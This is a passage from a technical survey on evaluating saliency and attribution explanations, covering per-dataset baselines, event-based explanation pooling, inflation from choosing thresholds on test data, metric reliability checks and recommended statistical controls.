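Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *A Global Dataset-Specific Any-Order Minimal Expectation Baseline for Saliency Scores*, proposed SimpleGCR, which sets a minimum level of performance for each dataset that useful saliency scores should reach. Setting the level per dataset helps because the same fidelity can be hard to reach on one dataset and easy to reach on another where a single symbol identifies the class. SimpleGCR works for scores of single inputs, pairs or larger groups. They applied it to current saliency methods on univariate time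 series from the same public collection as the 2023 experiments and concluded that the methods were suboptimal.

### Condensing local explanations with L2GTX

A GCR ties every score to a fixed position, so it copes badly with a pattern that occurs earlier in one series than in another. Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, instead pool explanations based on events, such as a rise, a fall, a peak or a trough. Their method needs only the model's predictions and works in five steps:

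1. For each selected series, alter random segments many times, group similar events into clusters, and fit a weighted linear surrogate that predicts the model's output from the number of events in each cluster. Keep the clusters with the largest weights.
2. Merge similar clusters from different series.
3. Compute the global importance of each merged cluster.
4. Choose a limited number of series that together cover the most important clusters.
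5. Summarise the events in these clusters by their average timing, duration or height, with standard deviations.

The method therefore condenses the explanations three times. It keeps only the top clusters for each series, merges clusters across series, and summarises only a few of the series. The user controls the merging by choosing a percentile of the distances between clusters. A higher percentile produces fewer, broader clusters.

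If M_ij is the importance of merged cluster j in series i, the global importance is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |M_{ij}|}.$$

This formula also relies on scores being comparable across series. A cluster with an importance of 0.9 in one series gets the same result as a cluster with 0.1 in each of nine series, so one series with unusually large weights can make a rare event look like a general pattern. The absolute values treat evidence for and against the class equally, but within one series, M_ij is a sum of signed weights. If a cluster with a weight of 0.4 is merged with one of −0.4, the two cancel in that series's total. Merging shortens the summary, but it can also change which events seem important.

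Mekonnen and colleagues report that fidelity remained stable on six datasets as they merged more clusters. They measure this fidelity, which they call global faithfulness, as the average R² of the local surrogates. The method fits those surrogates before it merges anything, so merging can change the average only by changing which series it includes. A stable average shows that the summary still draws on local surrogates that fit about equally well. It does not test whether a reader could predict the model's output from the summary itself, for example from a statement that a class typically has a rise near step 20. The GCR's fidelity measures this more directly because it comes from classifying new inputs with the pooled tables alone.

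## Choosing the threshold on the data that scores it

Most of the results so far depend on a cutoff, and researchers often choose it by its score on the same images they report results for. The MaxBoxAcc measure of Choe and colleagues does this by definition, and Schwenke and Atzmueller chose how to treat signs for each method using the measure they then reported. The best of several measured scores is too high on average, even if the choice of threshold makes no difference.

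### The best of ten equal thresholds

Suppose ten thresholds all have a true score of 0.50, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the best measured score averages 0.50 + 1.54 × 0.02 = 0.53. A 50% hit rate measured on 625 images has this standard deviation. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.005 and the best measured score averages 0.508.

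Errors at neighbouring thresholds are not independent, because cuts at the top 10% and the top 11% keep nearly the same pixels of the same images. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, each error consists of a part common to all thresholds and a part of its own. The common part moves all the scores together and has no effect on which one is highest. The expected excess of the best score is therefore

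$$e_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each error and eₙ is the average of the largest of n independent standard normal values. With a true score of 0.50 and σ = 0.02, the best measured score averages:

| Settings tried | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.531 | 0.522 | 0.510 |
| 100 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.516 |

In practice, the correlation is high between neighbouring thresholds and lower between distant ones, so the excess lies between the values the formula gives for the strongest and weakest correlations.

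A method with more settings has an advantage over one with fewer. If one method has ten thresholds, an equally good rival with ten thresholds and ten smoothing widths has 100 combinations. With independent errors, the rival's best score is 0.019 higher on average, and the rival wins 91% of comparisons because it has 100 of the 110 settings, each equally likely to score highest. If all 110 errors are equally correlated, the average margin shrinks, but the rival still wins 91% of comparisons.

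When thresholds differ in quality, part of the apparent gain from picking the top-scoring one is real. Suppose the true scores of the ten thresholds also vary around 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best measured score then averages 0.544 and the chosen threshold's true score averages 0.522, so half of the apparent gain is real.

Choosing among the test's own settings has the same effect. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three methods on MNIST with a deletion-style test, in which lower scores are better. They changed only what replaced the hidden pixels.

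| Method | Random noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. Both replacements are common in the literature, so a researcher could report either without attracting attention. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe how someone could search accepted settings like these for the one that most favours a chosen method or most widens its lead over the others.

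### When the metric rewards the cut itself

Scoring the chosen threshold on new images removes the inflation that comes from choosing it on the same images used to score it. But if the metric does not measure faithfulness, a threshold can raise the score on new images too without making the maps more faithful.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, joined four photographs into a mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and computed a saliency map for the target class. Their precision measure is the share of the map's positive scores that falls on the two target photographs. They concede that a method could get perfect scores by marking a single pixel. Suppose that maps have, on average, 60% of their positive score on the target photographs, but their highest pixel falls there in 90% of mosaics. Cutting every map down to its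 highest pixel raises average precision from 0.60 to 0.90, and does so on any fresh set of mosaics.

Their sensitivity measure has a similar weakness. It divides the sum of the positive scores on the target photographs by the total magnitude of all scores there. Taking absolute values leaves no negative scores, so sensitivity becomes 1 for every map, including a random one.

### How consistent the metrics are

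Researchers rarely know the correct map, so most studies of metrics test whether the results are at least consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their checks from psychological testing. They used each metric to rank the attribution methods on every image, then measured how well the rankings agreed across images, as psychologists do with rankings from different examiners.

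Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods, and an edge detector that does not use the network, on one network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They ran MoRF and LeRF tests and also measured the correlation between a pixel's score and the effect of changing that pixel alone. Earlier papers had calculated such measures in different ways, often without giving reasons, so the team replaced pixels either with the dataset's average colour or with random colours. Under MoRF, gradient times input ranked first with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first with random colours.

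Krippendorff's α measured agreement between images. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable.

An average over many images can still be reliable when α is low. With two methods and many images, α equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method wins. If that share is 60%, α is only 0.04, yet 10,000 images leave no real doubt about which method wins more often. The low values reported by Tomsett and colleagues are mainly a reason not to use such a score to choose a method for a single image. Some of the disagreement may also be genuine, since the best method can differ from image to image.

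Their comparison of MoRF with LeRF is harder to dismiss. The two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders, and the edge detector was among the best under LeRF. An edge detector gives low scores to large patches of even colour, and replacing those patches removes little information. Tuning a threshold on LeRF could therefore improve a map's score by making the map look more like an edge drawing.

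Fresz and colleagues applied the same check to their mosaic measures, using 10,000 ImageNet mosaics. α ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.52 to 0.67 for a second network, VGG-11. These values are mostly higher than those of 2019, but on VGG-11 only two of the seven measures, which always give the same α, exceeded 0.65. The highest α overall, 0.98, was for sensitivity on mosaics of two dog breeds that look alike, where the α for precision was only 0.24. Sensitivity probably ranks methods so consistently because it depends heavily on how many negative scores a method produces, which hardly changes from image to image. Its consistent ranking therefore reflects little about where the scores fall.

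Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, added a check that a metric cannot pass just by being consistent. Their framework, MetaQuantus, makes small and large changes to the input or the network's weights. A metric should rank the attribution methods as before when the change is too small to alter the prediction, and should give the maps worse scores when the change is large enough to alter it. An overall score from 0 to 1 combines these two results with statistical tests of whether the metric's values shifted. The table gives some of the ImageNet results for three attribution methods. Its first two columns average the results for input changes and weight changes.

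| Metric | Ranks kept after a small change | Worse score after a large change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping (a MoRF test) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Pointing game | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Relevance mass | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Gini index | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Faithfulness Correlation hides random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total saliency with the resulting drop in output. It kept a method's rank about a third of the time, as expected by chance with three methods. The pointing game kept its rankings, but its scores hardly changed when the network was disrupted, probably because the marked boxes are large enough for a poor map's peak to fall inside.

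The overall scores need careful interpretation because, as Hedström and colleagues stress, a reliable metric need not be a valid one. They tested a fake metric that always returns the same values. It passes both checks for small changes and fails both for large ones, so it scores 0.50, slightly more than Faithfulness Correlation. The Gini index scores clearly higher than 0.50, although it measures only sparsity.

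### Tests with a known answer

To check validity, researchers need cases where they know the right map. Tomsett and colleagues tried generated images but could derive true maps only for very simple models. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) take a less strict approach that works with ordinary networks. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class, and four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then computed maps with ten attribution methods and checked which metrics agreed best with the maps' similarity to the true shape.

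The metric they propose, ARCC, combines three quantities:

$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}}.$$

Here, ROAD is the difference in model confidence between hiding the lowest-ranked pixels and hiding the highest-ranked ones. Coherency is the correlation between a map and a second map computed from the image multiplied by the first map. Complexity is the average value of the map after scaling it to between 0 and 1.

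ARCC replaces an older combination, ADCC, which used Average Drop instead of ROAD. Average Drop measures how much the model's confidence falls when the image is multiplied by the map. A map with 0.5 at all but two pixels only dims the image. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it scored about as well as real maps on Average Drop and ADCC, but low on ROAD and ARCC. On the shapes dataset, ARCC agreed best with the known answer. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average Drop came last on both datasets.

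This improves on consistency checks because it can expose a metric that is consistently wrong. But like other overlap measures, the comparison with the whole shape may give a map a higher score for filling in parts that the network did not use.

ARCC also rewards sparsity directly. Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of a map's scores, which left ROAD at 0.71 but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. They present this as useful sensitivity to magnitude. By contrast, if a map's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, squaring them lowers complexity from 0.50 to 0.33. If ROAD stays at 0.70 and coherency at 0.90, ARCC rises from 0.66 to 0.74, even though the pixel ranking is the same.

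The same effect appears in Domeniconi and colleagues' tests of RefineCAM, a method that multiplies maps from several layers of a network. They compared multiplication with the geometric mean, which is a root of the same product and therefore gives the same pixel ranking and the same ROAD. Multiplication still had the higher ARCC for four of five base methods, for example 0.74 against 0.70 with LayerCAM as the base method. This difference must come from the size of the scores, although they suggest that multiplication filters noise better.

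Language researchers also test metrics for diagnosticity, which *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines as the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), replacing hard masks with soft ones raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Random guessing would give 0.5, so even the soft versions are weak, though ties may have lowered the figures. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations by editing the model so that researchers know which explanation is faithful.

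A metric can even tend to score unfaithful explanations above faithful ones. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared a masking metric with human judgements of the reasoning that language models write out before answering. The chance that a faithful text scored above an unfaithful one was only 0.349. A model that has really solved a problem can often recover the answer when some steps are missing, so removing them does little damage. Tuning on more data would reduce noise but would not correct such an error.

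### Controls

Choosing the threshold on one set of images and scoring it on another removes the excess that selection adds to the score. Splitting a test set in half raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.02 to 0.028, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results reverses most of that increase. If related images, such as two scans of one patient, are split between the halves, their shared errors carry over. The excess also gradually returns if researchers keep reusing the scoring set after seeing the result.

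An equal tuning budget gives every method the same number of settings to try. This matters even with separate data, because a method with more settings has more chances to find a threshold that really is better. But an equal budget can still favor some methods. On shared data, trying ten thresholds whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 adds 0.010 to the best score, while trying ten with a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.022. A small budget can also handicap a method that needs careful tuning.

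Plotting the score at every threshold shows whether one method's lead over another depends on a convenient cutoff. The horizontal axis should be the share of the input kept, so that each comparison uses kept sets of equal size. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a related correction for soft masks on language models, adjusting for how much information each method is expected to remove. Full curves take many more model runs, and if they cross, someone still has to decide which range matters. Averaging over the whole curve gives weight to cutoffs that nobody would use.

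The same approach works for the settings of the test. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking explanation methods across many settings instead of one. In their MNIST example, averaging each method's two ranks puts gradients first, LRP second and KernelSHAP third. The result still depends on which settings the researcher includes.

Applying the same cut to random maps shows how much of a gain comes from the cut alone. The random maps should go through the whole procedure, including the search for the best threshold, so that selection inflates their scores too. They should also be as smooth as the real maps, because hiding scattered pixels affects a network differently from hiding patches. This control reveals that a cut by itself raises the Gini index, since random maps also become sparser. It does not reveal a similar effect on relevance mass. If the marked region covers 20% of the image,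 a random map has about 20% of its score there both before and after a cut. For surrogates that pool many maps, SimpleGCR serves as a similar control by setting a minimum for each dataset.

Maps from a network with random weights are a stricter control, because they can still follow the edges and bright areas of the image. If thresholding raises their scores as much as it raises those of the real maps, the gain probably comes from the image rather than from what the network learned. Researchers have to score these maps against the original network, since a random network has no meaningful predictions to disturb. An edge detector can replace the random network and takes less computation. But a real network may rely on edges, so a small gap between its map and the control does not prove that its map is wrong, and a large gap shows only that the map depends on the learned weights.

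Agreement between metrics is useful only if the metrics fail in different ways. Relevance mass, mosaic precision and the Gini index can all rise when a cut removes weak scores, so their agreement adds little. A more useful combination is a masking test with two kinds of replacement, a measure that uses magnitudes, and a task with a planted signal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises researchers to report disagreements between metrics and not to treat any one metric as authoritative. A combined score such as ARCC can hide those disagreements unless researchers also report its components separately.

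Using more metrics also creates more chances for a lucky result, so researchers should choose them in advance and correct for their number. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings, and 4 of 8 tests with a linear model and 2 of 7 with a small neural network remained significant. Such a correction helps prevent false claims of an effect, but it does not lower an inflated best score. When sound metrics still disagree, the disagreement alone cannot show which is right.
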